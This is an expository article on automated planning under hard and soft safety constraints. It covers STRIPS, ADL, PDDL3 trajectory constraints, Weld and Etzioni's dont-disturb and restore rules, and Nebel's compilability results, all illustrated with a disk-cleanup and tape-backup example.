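# Planning under hard and soft safety constraints

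## What a planner does and where safety constraints enter

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with planners, which are programs that work out a course of action in advance. A planner takes a description of the current situation, a list of available actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) dates the field to about 1966, when researchers wanted to give a wheeled robot some autonomy. Applications since then include freight logistics, a NASA deep-space mission and video games.

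A goal specifies only part of what should be true at the end, and a planner will change anything else if that gets it to the goal sooner. A safety constraint is a requirement that protects some of what the goal leaves out, such as never deleting a file that has no copy elsewhere. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed that planners should accept such constraints alongside the goal, and worked out how an existing kind of planning algorithm could enforce them.

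### States, actions and plans

Planners describe the world with atoms, basic facts that are either true or false. A state is the set of atoms that are true at one moment. An action has a precondition, which must hold in the state where the action takes place, and effects, which are the changes it makes. In the simplest notation the effects form two lists: an add list of atoms that become true and a delete list of atoms that become false. If s is the current state and a is the action, the next state is

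(s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

and every atom on neither list keeps its value. Aiello and Georgievski define a classical planning problem by four sets: the atoms, the actions, the initial state and the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each precondition holds when its action's turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal.

Suppose a program manages a 100 GB disk that holds 95 GB, and an administrator tells it to bring usage below 90 GB. It can remove three files. A and B are 4 GB each and have no copy on the backup tape, while C is 1 GB and has one. Each file f needs only two atoms: file(f), true while f is on the disk, and on-tape(f), true if the tape holds a copy of f. The initial state is then {file(A), file(B), file(C), on-tape(C)}. The action remove(f) requires file(f) and deletes that atom from the state, and backup(f) requires file(f) and adds on-tape(f).

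| Files removed | GB left on disk | Below 90? | Lost if nobody makes a backup first |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94 | no | nothing |
| A | 91 | no | A |
| A and C | 90 | no | A |
| A and B | 87 | yes | A and B |
| A, B and C | 86 | yes | A and B |

C is the only file the program can remove without loss, but it is too small to help, because removing A and C leaves exactly 90 GB, which is still too much. So the program must remove both A and B. Plain atoms can't represent numbers, but here the goal can be stated as two conditions on atoms, that file(A) is false and file(B) is false.

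The shortest plan is remove(A), remove(B). It is correct by the definition above, but it destroys two files that have no copy. The atom on-tape(f) occurs neither in the goal nor in the precondition of remove(f), so an ordinary search does not take it into account. A plan of four actions, backup(A), backup(B), remove(A), remove(B), frees the same space without losing either file. The program can reach 32 states from the initial state. Eight of them satisfy the goal, and the tape holds both A and B in only two of those eight.

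The administrator could add the tape copies to the goal, and that would work for this request, but they would have to foresee the damage again with every new one. Someone writes a constraint once, and it applies to every goal that follows.

### What classical planning assumes

Weld and Etzioni adopted the usual assumptions of classical planning. The planner has complete and correct information about the initial state. Each action has one predictable outcome and happens in a single indivisible step. Only the planner's actions change the world. Aiello and Georgievski also list the assumptions that the number of states is finite, that a plan either satisfies the goal or does not, and that time is not represented explicitly.

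The disk example depends on all of these assumptions. The four-action plan protects A and B only if the program's record of the tape is right, backup(A) never stops halfway, and no other program overwrites the tape in the meantime. Some planners drop one or more of these assumptions, but the basic methods for enforcing constraints are easiest to understand when they all hold.

### Two ways to search

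Forward search starts in the initial state, picks an action whose precondition holds, computes the next state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or has to backtrack and try another action. In the disk example, six actions are possible at the first step: a removal and a backup for each file (backing up C again changes nothing). The method's weakness is that it also tries actions irrelevant to the goal. On a disk with ten thousand files, there would be twenty thousand possible actions at the first step. Aiello and Georgievski describe a logistics problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, where the action of loading a container has 45 million instances. Forward search becomes practical only with heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal and which current planners derive automatically from the problem description.

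Forward search makes safety constraints on states easy to check, because it produces a complete state after every action and the planner only has to evaluate a formula in that state. A planner could discard any state in which some file is neither on the disk nor on the tape, which would rule out the two-action plan at its first step.

The other kind of search works on plans instead of states. It begins with a plan that contains only two dummy actions, a start whose effects are the initial state and a finish whose precondition is the goal. It then adds actions until every precondition has a supplier. Suppose the administrator has asked for the tape copies as well as the free space. The finish needs on-tape(A), so the planner inserts backup(A). It also needs file(A) to be false, so the planner inserts remove(A). The planner records each dependency as a causal link, for example that the start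 supplies file(A) to backup(A). But remove(A) deletes file(A), and if it came first, backup(A) would have nothing to copy. Planning researchers call this a threat to the link, and the planner removes it by placing remove(A) after backup(A). It orders the actions for B the same way. No other ordering matters, so the planner imposes none, and the resulting partly ordered plan represents six different sequences.

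Such a plan includes only actions that supply something missing, so it never involves the ten thousand other files. The drawback is that the planner has no definite state between two steps in which to evaluate a constraint, and a safe plan has to respect the constraint in all six sequences. Weld and Etzioni worked with planners of this kind, which explains much about the form of their method. Threat detection already checks whether an action's effect could undo something the plan needs, and they extended it to check whether the effect could undo something a constraint protects.

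Deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, whichever kind of search is used. A computer can do it with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but every other problem with that property reduces to it, and no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Aiello and Georgievski caution that worst cases may be a poor guide to typical ones, which is why the field also compares planners on benchmark problems. They also note that the question can be answered in polynomial time if actions have no delete lists and no negative preconditions. That doesn't help here, because the action remove(f) needs a delete list.

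### The questions of 1994

The disk example is a worked version of a scenario from Weld and Etzioni, in which a softbot (a software robot) is ordered to reduce disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files without backing them up to tape. In a second scenario, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. Their paper's title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, and which takes precedence over obedience.

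From this they drew four questions. How should one formalise "harm"? How can an agent avoid harmful actions with an acceptable amount of computation? What should it do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? And when should it prevent a person from harming herself?

They answered the first three with definitions and algorithms. For the fourth they only sketched an approach, in which a constraint also names the agents whose actions it covers, so that the program would prevent or repair other people's mistakes. They were sceptical of this approach because the program has no information about what the other users are trying to do, so its repairs might undo their work. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing its job, and they guessed that users would find it extremely annoying.

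Weld and Etzioni considered three alternatives before settling on constraints. The most obvious was a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world by how good they are. They objected that this turns planning into optimisation, since a planner with a goal can stop at the first plan that works, but one with a utility function is looking for the best plan and may have to examine all of them. This objection is weaker as a claim about worst cases, because finding any plan at all is already PSPACE-complete, and Aiello and Georgievski place finding a plan of at most a given length in the same class. It is stronger in practice, because proving that no better plan exists takes extra work. A utility function for the disk would also need a number for how bad losing a file is relative to the time it takes to write a tape. A constraint needs no such number, but without one it cannot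 express a trade-off. Weld and Etzioni conceded that their language was less expressive, and they left open whether planners could handle trade-offs without computationally demanding decision-theoretic techniques.

The next candidate was a general temporal logic, a language for statements about what holds at which times. With it, an agent could prove before each action that the action does no harm. They called the idea elegant but computationally intractable. They also considered ILP and ZENO (Weld co-authored the latter), two planners of the day that accepted goals mentioning times, but judged both too inefficient for the purpose. Their objection was more to the methods available at the time than to the idea, and a restricted form of temporal constraint later entered the standard planning language.

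The last option was to do without planning. A reactive agent responds to each situation directly, and an engineer can try to make those responses safe. The engineer has to repeat this work, however, for each goal the agent might receive and for each user with a different notion of harm. That may be reasonable for a device with one job and one owner, but it is poorly suited to a softbot that takes orders from many people.

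### Hard and soft constraints

They instead restricted the content and form of a theory of harm so that checking takes little computation. They also ranked constraints against goals, which gives the two kinds of constraint that later work still distinguishes. A hard constraint is one that every acceptable plan must meet, even if the goal then becomes unreachable. A soft constraint is one that a plan should meet where it can, but that may give way to the goal or be traded against the plan's cost. Their hard constraint, dont-disturb, ranks above the goal, and their soft constraint, restore, ranks below it.

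Suppose the tape has room for only one more file. If the rule about copies is hard, no acceptable plan exists, and the program should reject the order and leave the disk at 95 GB. If the rule is soft, the program should back up one file and delete both. Whether the rule should be hard or soft depends on what is in the files, and somebody has to decide before the planner runs.

A constraint can enter the process at several points. The planner can test it during the search, as in the two methods above. Someone can also write it into the action descriptions. For example, if remove(f) is given the extra precondition on-tape(f), an unmodified planner finds the four-action plan. Or a separate program can check the finished plan. All three approaches rely on the action descriptions, so they can catch only what the language of those descriptions can express.

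### From STRIPS to PDDL3

The oldest of the languages is STRIPS, named after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planner for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects, and a conference paper followed in 1971. They introduced the add and delete lists to address the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. An earlier theorem-proving system by Cordell Green needed separate axioms for this, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes listed only what an action changes and assumed that all other facts stayed the same.

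In *ADL*, Pednault (1989) looked for a middle ground between STRIPS and the situation calculus, a far more expressive logic of action. ADL allows effects that occur only under a stated condition and effects that apply to every object of a given kind. The 1994 proposal used an action language based on it. In the planning literature, "ADL" now usually means a part of the later language PDDL. *On the Relative Expressiveness of ADL and Golog* uses the term this way but notes some differences from Pednault's original.

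The languages A, B and C are a side branch used for the logical study of actions. *Action Languages* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1998) collects their definitions. A is essentially the propositional part of ADL. B adds indirect effects, such as a spring-loaded suitcase opening once both its latches are up, whichever moved last. C makes it convenient to describe simultaneous actions and actions with uncertain outcomes, and lets the modeller choose which facts persist by default.

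A committee led by Drew McDermott, which included Weld, wrote PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, for the 1998 planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, identify the input language of UCPOP, a partial-order planner for ADL, as its most direct ancestor. Their manual has a field for safety constraints, cites the 1994 paper and uses the file-or-tape rule as its example. PDDL's rule is weaker, though, because a plan may break a constraint as long as the constraint is true again by the end. This makes no difference in the disk example, since after remove(A) there is nothing left for backup(A) to copy. But it allows damage that a plan can reverse, such as making a private file readable for a few steps.

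PDDL3, the version for the 2006 competition, added conditions on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through, and preferences, which a plan may violate for a penalty. Drescher and Thielscher worked out a formal semantics for part of PDDL3 and treat that part as basic ADL with plan constraints added.

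## Describing actions so that harm can be detected

An atom that an action does not list keeps its value, so omitting an effect amounts to asserting that it does not happen. Forward search and Weld and Etzioni's threat check both rely on the listed effects, so neither can detect an unlisted change.

In the extreme case, a constraint protects an atom that no action changes, so every plan passes. A designer can rule this out by checking which actions change each atom in the constraint. It is harder to notice when a description lists an effect under the wrong circumstances, or lists the direct damage but omits its consequences.

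### Effects that depend on the state

The add and delete lists of a STRIPS action are fixed, but the effects of a real command often depend on the situation. Suppose the atom in(f,d) is true while file f is in directory d, and the program can run clear(d), which deletes every file in d. The files that clear(d) destroys depend on what d contains when the command runs.

A conditional effect consists of a condition and the changes that the action makes if the condition holds when it is executed. Nebel (2000), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, writes it as Γ ⇒ L, where Γ is the condition and L is a set of literals. A literal is an atom, which the action makes true, or a negated atom, which it makes false. To execute the action in state s, the planner first collects the active effects:

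A(s) = all literals in L, for every Γ ⇒ L whose Γ is true in s

It then computes the next state as

s′ = (s \ {p : ¬p ∈ A(s)}) ∪ {p : p ∈ A(s)}

The action has no result if its precondition is false in s, or if A(s) contains both an atom and its negation. The planner tests all the conditions in the old state and makes all the changes at once, so one effect cannot trigger another effect of the same action.

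Nebel's example is the typesetting command latex. It needs a source file and always produces an output file, but the citations in the output are correct only if a bibliography file already exists. The bibliography file is not a precondition, because the command runs without it. An action cannot be taken when one of its preconditions is false, but it can be taken when the condition on an effect is false, and then that effect does not occur. Conditional effects are therefore a natural way to describe actions that are dangerous only in some circumstances, and DESPITE, a benchmark for language models that write plans, encodes its dangers this way.

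For ten files, clear(d) needs ten conditional effects that differ only in the name of the file. A universally quantified effect replaces them with one. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, write it as ∀z: c ▷ e. For every way of substituting objects for the variables z, the action brings about e if c holds. In PDDL the whole command is:

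```
(:action clear
  :parameters (?d)
  :effect (forall (?f)
            (when (in ?f ?d)
                  (and (not (file ?f))
                       (not (in ?f ?d))))))
```

The planner chooses the directory ?d, which is a parameter, but not ?f, because the command affects every file that meets the condition.

ADL and PDDL also allow quantifiers and "or" in preconditions. A cautious version of clear(d) could require that every file in the directory has a copy on the tape:

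∀f (in(f,d) → on-tape(f))

This is a disjunction for each file f, which is true if f is not in d or the tape holds f. A precondition with ∃ could require that at least one tape drive is free without naming the drive.

### The same command without conditional effects

In plain STRIPS, one action cannot describe clear(d). An action that made file(f) false for all ten files would also mark files in other directories as deleted. The modeller therefore has to write one action for each possible set of files in d. The variant for a directory that holds only A and B requires that A and B are in d and the other eight files are not, and it deletes A and B. Each of the ten files may or may not be in d, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 variants, exactly one of which applies in any state. With twenty files there are more than a million. The cautious precondition causes the same growth if the language has no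 "or", because each file can satisfy it in two ways.

If clear(d) were replaced with ten separate removals, the planner could remove only the files that have copies, which the real command cannot do. The resulting plan would be safe in the model, but carrying it out with the real command would also delete the files that have no copies.

Nebel asked in general which features of an action language a translator can remove, and at what price. The complexity of planning does not distinguish the languages, since deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete for all of them, from basic STRIPS to the richest one he considered. He therefore measured how concisely each language can express actions and plans. His translations, which he calls compilation schemes, have to meet these conditions:

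- The translated problem has a plan exactly when the original has one.
- The translated description is at most polynomially larger than the original.
- The translation of the actions does not depend on the initial state or the goal. Otherwise the translator could solve the problem itself and output a trivial one.

The translation may take any amount of time. If Δ is a plan for the original problem and Δ′ is the corresponding plan for the translated one, a scheme preserves plan size exactly if |Δ′| ≤ |Δ| + k, and linearly if |Δ′| ≤ c·|Δ| + k. The constants c and k must be the same for all problems. A scheme preserves plan size polynomially if |Δ′| is at most a polynomial in the sizes of the original plan and problem.

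He proved that STRIPS with conditional effects, negated conditions and incomplete states cannot be compiled into STRIPS with arbitrary Boolean formulas and incomplete states but no conditional effects if plan size may grow only linearly. A corollary extends this to every language with conditional effects in the family he studied. The theorem does not depend on any unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP.

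Nebel's proof uses an action that copies n atoms at once, but the same argument works for clear(d). Suppose n files are on the disk and any subset of them may be in d. The original command handles each of the 2^n possible contents in one step. A translation that preserves plan size linearly can use at most a fixed number of steps for this, chosen from only polynomially many actions, so the number of different plans is also polynomial in n. Once n is large enough, the same plan must be used for two different contents. Some file is in d in one case and elsewhere in the other. Without conditional effects, a plan makes the same changes wherever it starts, so if it deletes that file when it is in d, it also wrongly deletes it when it is elsewhere.

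Clumsy modelling does not explain the 1,024 variants. Gazen and Knoblock's 1997 translation produced exponentially many actions, and Nebel's theorem shows that no translation can avoid this if plans may grow only linearly.

A compact translation does exist if plans may grow polynomially. It replaces each action with a sequence of small ones. One action opens the sequence, then the planner tests each conditional effect in turn and records whether its condition holds. Another action closes the tests, the planner copies the recorded changes into the state one at a time, and a last action ends the sequence. Additional atoms prevent the planner from skipping a test or stopping early. An action with m conditional effects takes at most 3 + 2m steps. For clear(d) with ten files, m is 20 because each file has two atoms to change, so one command can take up to 43 steps.

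This translation needs care when a constraint applies to every state. Suppose a command archive(f) moves a file from disk to tape in a single step. The translated version may delete the file from the disk before it adds the copy to the tape, so that the file is briefly in neither place. The planner should therefore check the constraint only at the end of each sequence, because the states in between never occur when the real command runs.

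The other features in Nebel's study have different prices:

| Feature to remove | Plan growth if the description grows only polynomially |
|---|---|
| Negative preconditions or incomplete states, in a language without Boolean formulas | at most a constant number of extra steps |
| Conditional effects, with complete states | more than linear, but a factor of 3 + 2m is enough |
| Boolean formulas, with complete states | more than linear, but a factor of q + 1 is enough, where q is the largest number of subformulas in a precondition |
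| Boolean formulas or incomplete states, from a language that has both | more than polynomial, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false |

A translator can easily handle negation by introducing a new atom such as gone(f), making every action that deletes file(f) add gone(f), and making every action that adds file(f) delete gone(f). Incomplete states cause more trouble for safety than the first row of the table suggests. If it is unknown whether A is in d, the planner cannot determine whether clear(d) deletes A. Nebel's definition then makes the action unusable. He calls this an arbitrary choice and mentions an alternative in which the planner treats the affected atoms as unknown afterwards. Weld and Etzioni avoided the question by assuming complete information.

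Nebel doubted that polynomial growth was of much practical use, since the planners of his day could handle far fewer than a hundred steps. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning*, which describes the problems of the 2004 planning competition, reports that in practice the extra steps become a burden with more than about 20 conditional effects, and that the search also has to choose an order for them. It recommends listing all the variants wherever feasible. Most modellers no longer have to choose between adding steps and listing variants. According to *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), which uses conditional effects to learn action descriptions, the competition now requires support for conditional effects, and many planners handle them without translating them away.

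### What quantifiers add and what grounding costs

When the set of objects is finite and known, quantifiers are abbreviations. "For every file" stands for a conjunction with one part per file, and "for some file" stands for the corresponding disjunction. Nebel's results concern languages without variables, so they apply to a quantified description once a program has expanded its quantifiers.

The abbreviation still matters for safety. If a modeller lists the effects of clear(d) by hand for ten files and somebody later saves an eleventh in the directory, the description won't include an effect on the new file, so the planner would predict that clear(d) leaves it on the disk. With the quantified effect, the modeller only has to add the new file to the list of objects.

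Most planners ground the description before they search, which means they replace each action schema with one copy for every combination of objects. A schema with k parameters has up to n^k copies if there are n objects for each parameter. With 10,000 files and 100 directories, an action that moves a file from one directory to another has about 100 million copies. The action clear(d) has one parameter and therefore only 100 copies, but each copy has a conditional effect for every file, so there are a million conditional effects in total.

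Mantenoglou and colleagues measured the difference on 280 problems based on the latest planning competition, using compilers that write trajectory constraints into the actions. A compiler that works without grounding produced 7 actions on average, while one that grounds first produced about 21,000. The largest grounded problem had 411,000 actions and 1.8 million effects. Some planners also skip grounding, but they still have limited support for conditional effects and complex preconditions, the features that describe harm most compactly.

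### Indirect effects and the cost of leaving one out

An action can have indirect effects. For example, a person who walks to another room also moves the phone in their pocket. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) defines the ramification problem as the problem of handling such effects, which follow from general laws and are not listed in the action's description.

Weld and Etzioni avoided the problem by banning domain axioms, which are general statements that hold in every state. Each action in their framework has to list every atom it changes, directly or indirectly. Their example comes from the blocks world, a standard test problem in which a robot arm stacks blocks. When the arm moves block A from block B to block C, the action has to delete on(A,B) and list clear(B) as a separate effect, although one could define a clear block as one with nothing on it. They called this unpalatable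 but standard practice. The ban keeps the safety check simple, because the planner only has to go through a list, but the check can miss harm from any effect the list omits.

In the disk example, suppose the tape drive always starts writing at the beginning of the tape, so that each backup overwrites the previous one. The tape then never holds more than one file. A correct description of backup(f) adds on-tape(f) and makes on-tape(g) false for every other file g. Suppose the modeller writes down the new copy and forgets the overwritten one. The constraint is that every file must be on the disk or on the tape, and the planner proposes the familiar plan of four actions:

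| After this step | Files on disk | Tape according to the model | Actual tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | A, B, C | C | C |
| backup(A) | A, B, C | A, C | A |
| backup(B) | A, B, C | A, B, C | B |
| remove(A) | B, C | A, B, C | B |
| remove(B) | C | A, B, C | B |

The plan satisfies the constraint in every state of the model, but file A is gone after the third action. If the modeller had listed the missing effect, the planner would have found that no plan can free enough space and keep both files, and it would have rejected the order. Checking the finished plan with a second program does not reveal the loss if that program uses the same description. Regression, which works out what must be true before an action for a formula to be true after it, also misses the loss because it starts from the same effects.

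Omitting an action's protective effect does less harm than omitting a destructive one. If the modeller forgets that backup(f) adds on-tape(f), the planner finds no acceptable plan, and somebody will probably look for the reason. If the modeller forgets that an action overwrites a copy, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone needs that copy.

The work also grows with the model. Every command that writes to the tape has to list the overwritten copies, including commands other people add later. When someone discovers a new dependency, they have to go back through all the existing actions.

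### Stating indirect effects as laws

The action languages B and C let the modeller state such a dependency once. Gelfond and Lifschitz define two kinds of statement for B. A dynamic law has the form "a causes L if F" and gives a direct effect of action a. A static law has the form "L if F" and applies within every state. For the tape, the modeller would write:

- backup(f) causes on-tape(f) if file(f)
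- ¬on-tape(g) if on-tape(f), for every two different files f and g

The static law also covers any command that someone adds later, as long as its description includes the new copy.

To define the next state, B treats a state as a set of literals, with either p or ¬p for each atom p. If E is the set of direct effects, then s′ can follow s when

s′ = Cn(E ∪ (s ∩ s′))

Here s ∩ s′ contains the facts that stay the same, and Cn adds everything that follows from the static laws. The new state appears on both sides, so the equation is a test for a proposed state. Suppose A and B are on the disk, the tape holds a copy of A, and the program runs backup(B). The direct effect is on-tape(B), and the facts that stay the same are file(A) and file(B). By the static law, on-tape(B) implies ¬on-tape(A). These four facts make up the proposed new state, so it passes the test, and the planner's model now includes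 the loss of the copy of A.

A static law works in one direction only, like a rule of inference, which prevents a mistake that an ordinary logical implication would allow. Suppose one latch of the spring-loaded suitcase is up and somebody lifts the other. The implication "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" would also be true if the first latch dropped and the suitcase stayed shut. In B that outcome fails the test, because the first latch being down is not a direct effect of the action, was not already true, and does not follow from any law.

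In C, everything that is true must have a cause. Its static laws have the form "caused F if G", and its dynamic laws add "after U" for what held or happened before. A state s′ can follow s only if it is the one assignment of truth values that satisfies everything the applicable laws cause. Facts persist automatically in B, but in C the modeller has to write a law for this, which says that p has a cause if p is true both before and after. If the modeller forgets that law for file(C), nothing determines whether file C is still on the disk after a backup. No state then qualifies as the next one, so the planner cannot use the action, and the modeller will notice. But if only the law about overwriting is missing, C produces the same wrong tape contents as STRIPS.

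C also has an abbreviation, "always F", that rules out every state in which F is false. A modeller could use it to write the constraint itself, that every file is always on the disk or on the tape. The action remove(A) would then be impossible while the tape holds no copy of A. This leads to safe plans, but it treats a rule for the program as a fact about the disk. If a file is already lost at the start, no state in the description matches the real situation.

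The languages B and C agree on a large class of descriptions. In *The Common Core of Action Languages B and C* (2012), Gelfond and Lifschitz proved that a modeller can translate B into C by rewriting each law and adding persistence laws, if the static laws contain no cycle. The tape law meets this condition. Their example of a cycle that breaks the translation is the pair "p if q" and "q if p", which a modeller might write to make p and q synonyms. If p and q are both false and no action occurs, they stay false in B but may both become true in C, because each counts as the cause of the other. If p meant that a file is on the disk and q that it is readable, a deleted file could reappear in the model without any action. Writing the equivalence of p and q as a single law avoids this.

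Since the 2004 competition, PDDL has had a restricted form of static law called a derived predicate. The planner recomputes it from a rule in every state, so a modeller can define once when a block is clear instead of updating it in every action. But no action may list a derived predicate among its effects, so on-tape(f) can't be one as it stands, because backup(f) sets it directly. The modeller still has to list the overwritten copies in every action that writes to the tape.

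## Writing the constraint: never, put back afterwards, or prefer not

Once the action descriptions list the changes that matter, somebody has to state which of them are unacceptable. A rule like "don't lose any files" doesn't specify whether it applies at every moment or only at the end of the plan, whether it covers files lost last week, or whether a direct order can override it. The constraint languages differ mainly in how they handle these points.

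### Never: dont-disturb

Weld and Etzioni wrote the rule for the disk like this:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

The atom written.to.tape(f) is true if the tape holds a copy of f, and isa(f, file) is true as long as f exists as a file. In the notation of the disk example, the formula is on-tape(f) ∨ file(f). The sign ∨ means "or" and allows both, so the formula is false only if f is neither on the tape nor on the disk. The letter f is a free variable, so the rule covers every object. Replacing f with a particular object gives an instance of the formula, such as on-tape(A) ∨ file(A). Logicians call this replacement a substitution, θ, and write Cθ for the resulting instance of a formula C.

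Let s₀ be the initial state and sⱼ the state after the j-th action. A sequence of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every substitution θ and every j from 1 to n:

if Cθ is true in s₀, then Cθ is true in sⱼ

A partly ordered plan satisfies the constraint only if all the sequences it represents do. C can be any logical formula without function symbols.

In the disk example, all three instances are true at the start, because A and B are on the disk and C is on both disk and tape. A plan that runs remove(A) before backup(A) is unsafe, because the removal makes the instance for A false. If backup(A) comes first, on-tape(A) keeps the instance true after the removal. The program may remove C at any time.

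Weld and Etzioni's other example of such a rule is that an agent should never handle a gun. In their notation, this could be written as dont-disturb(¬holding(gun)), which works if the action descriptions record what the agent is holding.

### Put back afterwards: restore

Some rules only need to hold once the program has finished. If it searches through old mail, it may have to decompress files, and that is fine as long as it compresses them again. Weld and Etzioni wrote this as restore(compressed(f)). With G for the goal, a sequence of n actions satisfies restore(C) if, for every substitution θ:

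if Cθ is true in s₀, then Cθ is true in sₙ, or G implies ¬Cθ

The constraint applies only to the last state, and the final clause exempts anything the user's order contradicts. If a user tells the program to decompress a report, the goal implies that the report is not compressed, so the program does not have to compress it again.

Dont-disturb always ranks above the goal, and the goal always ranks above restore, with no numbers involved. The program must refuse an order if carrying it out requires breaking a dont-disturb constraint, however important the order is, but it must never refuse an order because of the amount of mess it would leave.

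The definition of restore is slightly stricter than this ranking. Suppose again that the tape has room for only one more file, but the rule about copies is now a restore constraint. The goal of having A and B off the disk does not imply that B has no copy, so the exception doesn't apply, and a plan that backs up A and deletes both files violates the constraint. Weld and Etzioni still wanted the program to carry out such an order, and their clean-up procedure abandons whatever it cannot put back. The ranking therefore determines what the program should do when no plan can satisfy the definition.

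### The operators of PDDL3

PDDL3 has a larger vocabulary. Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, introduced trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole series of states s₀, …, sₙ that a plan passes through. They took the operators from temporal logic but did not allow one operator inside another, and they banned them from action preconditions. Five of the operators are qualitative, meaning that they involve no numbers:

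| Constraint | Condition | Safety example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | Every file is on the disk or on the tape |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | The program verifies the tape at some point |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken run of states | The tape is writable during one period only |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in a state, ψ is true in an earlier one | The disk is empty only after somebody has approved it |
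| sometime-after φ ψ | if φ is true in a state, ψ is true in that state or a later one | If a private file becomes readable, an alert goes out |

Other operators set deadlines. In Gerevini and Long's example, a rover must be at its recharging point within 10 time units whenever its energy falls below 5.

A modeller can put a constraint in the file that describes a single problem or in the domain file, which holds the actions and applies to every problem. Gerevini and Long allowed constraints in the domain file because some are "safety conditions, or operating conditions, that are not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must satisfy. They gave legal constraints and operating procedures as examples. The administrator's rule should apply to every order, so it also belongs in the domain file.

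All of these constraints are hard unless the modeller marks them as preferences. The following lines contain one of each kind:

```
(:constraints
  (and (forall (?f)
         (always (or (file ?f) (on-tape ?f))))
       (forall (?f)
         (preference tidy
           (at end (compressed ?f))))))

(:metric minimize
  (+ (tape-minutes)
     (* 10 (is-violated tidy))))
```

The first constraint is hard, while the second is a preference named tidy, which a valid plan may violate. The operator "at end" refers to the last state. The expression (is-violated tidy) counts the violations, so each file the plan leaves uncompressed adds as much to the metric as ten minutes of tape time. A planner that optimises this metric searches for the valid plan with the lowest total. Violation has no degrees, so a preference of the form "always φ" adds the same penalty whether φ is false for one step or for the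 whole plan.

Like restore, a preference ranks below an ordinary goal, but the planner also weighs it against the other terms in the metric. In PDDL3 the goal can be a preference too. If an administrator gives free space a weight of 5 and each lost file a weight of 100, the best plan may be to leave the disk alone.

### Which violations count

The definitions of dont-disturb and always are closely related. By definition, dont-disturb(C) concerns only the instances that are true in s₀, and it requires each of them to be true in s₁, …, sₙ. Since these instances are true in s₀ as well, they must be true in every state, which is the definition of always. Therefore:

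dont-disturb(C) = always Cθ, for every θ such that Cθ is true in s₀

Similarly, restore(C) amounts to "at end Cθ" for every instance that is true in s₀ and that the goal does not contradict. An always constraint compares a plan with the rule itself, while dont-disturb and restore compare it with the situation when the program received its order. The next table shows this difference for a single instance.

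| Truth of the instance during the plan | always | dont-disturb | restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| true throughout | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| true, then false, then true again | violated | violated | satisfied |
| true, then false until the end | violated | violated | violated, unless the goal implies it |
| false throughout | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| false, then true, then false again | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

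The last two rows matter when the constraint is already violated at the start. Suppose the program's records list a fourth file, D, which somebody has deleted without making a copy. The instance on-tape(D) ∨ file(D) is then false in s₀. An "always" rule for every file also applies to s₀, so no plan can satisfy it, and the administrator's order becomes unsolvable even though it doesn't involve D. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) presents the compiler TCORE, which checks for this before it processes any action and reports that the problem has no solution. With dont-disturb, D is unprotected but the other three files remain protected, so the four-action plan is acceptable.

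An absolute rule can even prevent the program from ending a violation. If the rule is that the disk must always be less than 90% full, and the disk is already 95% full when an order to free space arrives, the program has to reject the order.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a rule protects all of Gore's files from being read by others, but his .plan file is already readable. The program only has to avoid making any of his other files readable, and doesn't have to protect the .plan file.

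A modeller can get the same behaviour in PDDL3 with an additional atom. Before planning, a small program evaluates on-tape(f) ∨ file(f) for each file in the initial state and adds protected(f) wherever it is true. No action changes this atom. The constraint in the domain file is then:

always ∀f (protected(f) → on-tape(f) ∨ file(f))

The baseline also has the drawback that it resets with every order, so a violation that exists when an order arrives is accepted. If the first order forces the program to leave a file uncompressed, restore(compressed(f)) does not require the program to compress that file during the second. Similarly, if the program recovers D from an old laptop during a plan, dont-disturb allows it to delete D again before the plan ends, because D's instance was false at the start. The same applies to any file the program creates during the plan. This is convenient for temporary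 files, but it leaves the result of a long computation unprotected.

### Why dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other

A user can write two "always" constraints that no plan can satisfy together, such as always p and always ¬p. Weld and Etzioni point out that the consistency of ordinary behavioural constraints is undecidable in general, because a method for deciding it would also decide whether any given formula of first-order logic can be true. If the list of objects is fixed and finite, a program can check consistency, though it may take a long time.

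The problem doesn't arise with dont-disturb, which is why Weld and Etzioni considered it critical that the constraint forbids only new violations. A plan with no actions never leaves s₀, so it changes nothing and satisfies every possible dont-disturb constraint. Any set of these constraints is therefore consistent. The same argument works for restore. Several users can each add rules without checking them against the others, and at worst the program has to refuse an order. It could have to refuse often, though, because the argument guarantees only that doing nothing is safe.

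### Constraints on actions

Gerevini and Long saw some value in constraints that mention actions, but they restricted PDDL3 constraints to states. Sometimes the states do not contain enough information to distinguish two actions. Suppose the program also has a command shred(f), which overwrites a file before deleting it so that nobody can recover it. If the model records only whether the file is on the disk, remove(A) and shred(A) lead to the same next state, and no constraint on states can allow one and forbid the other.

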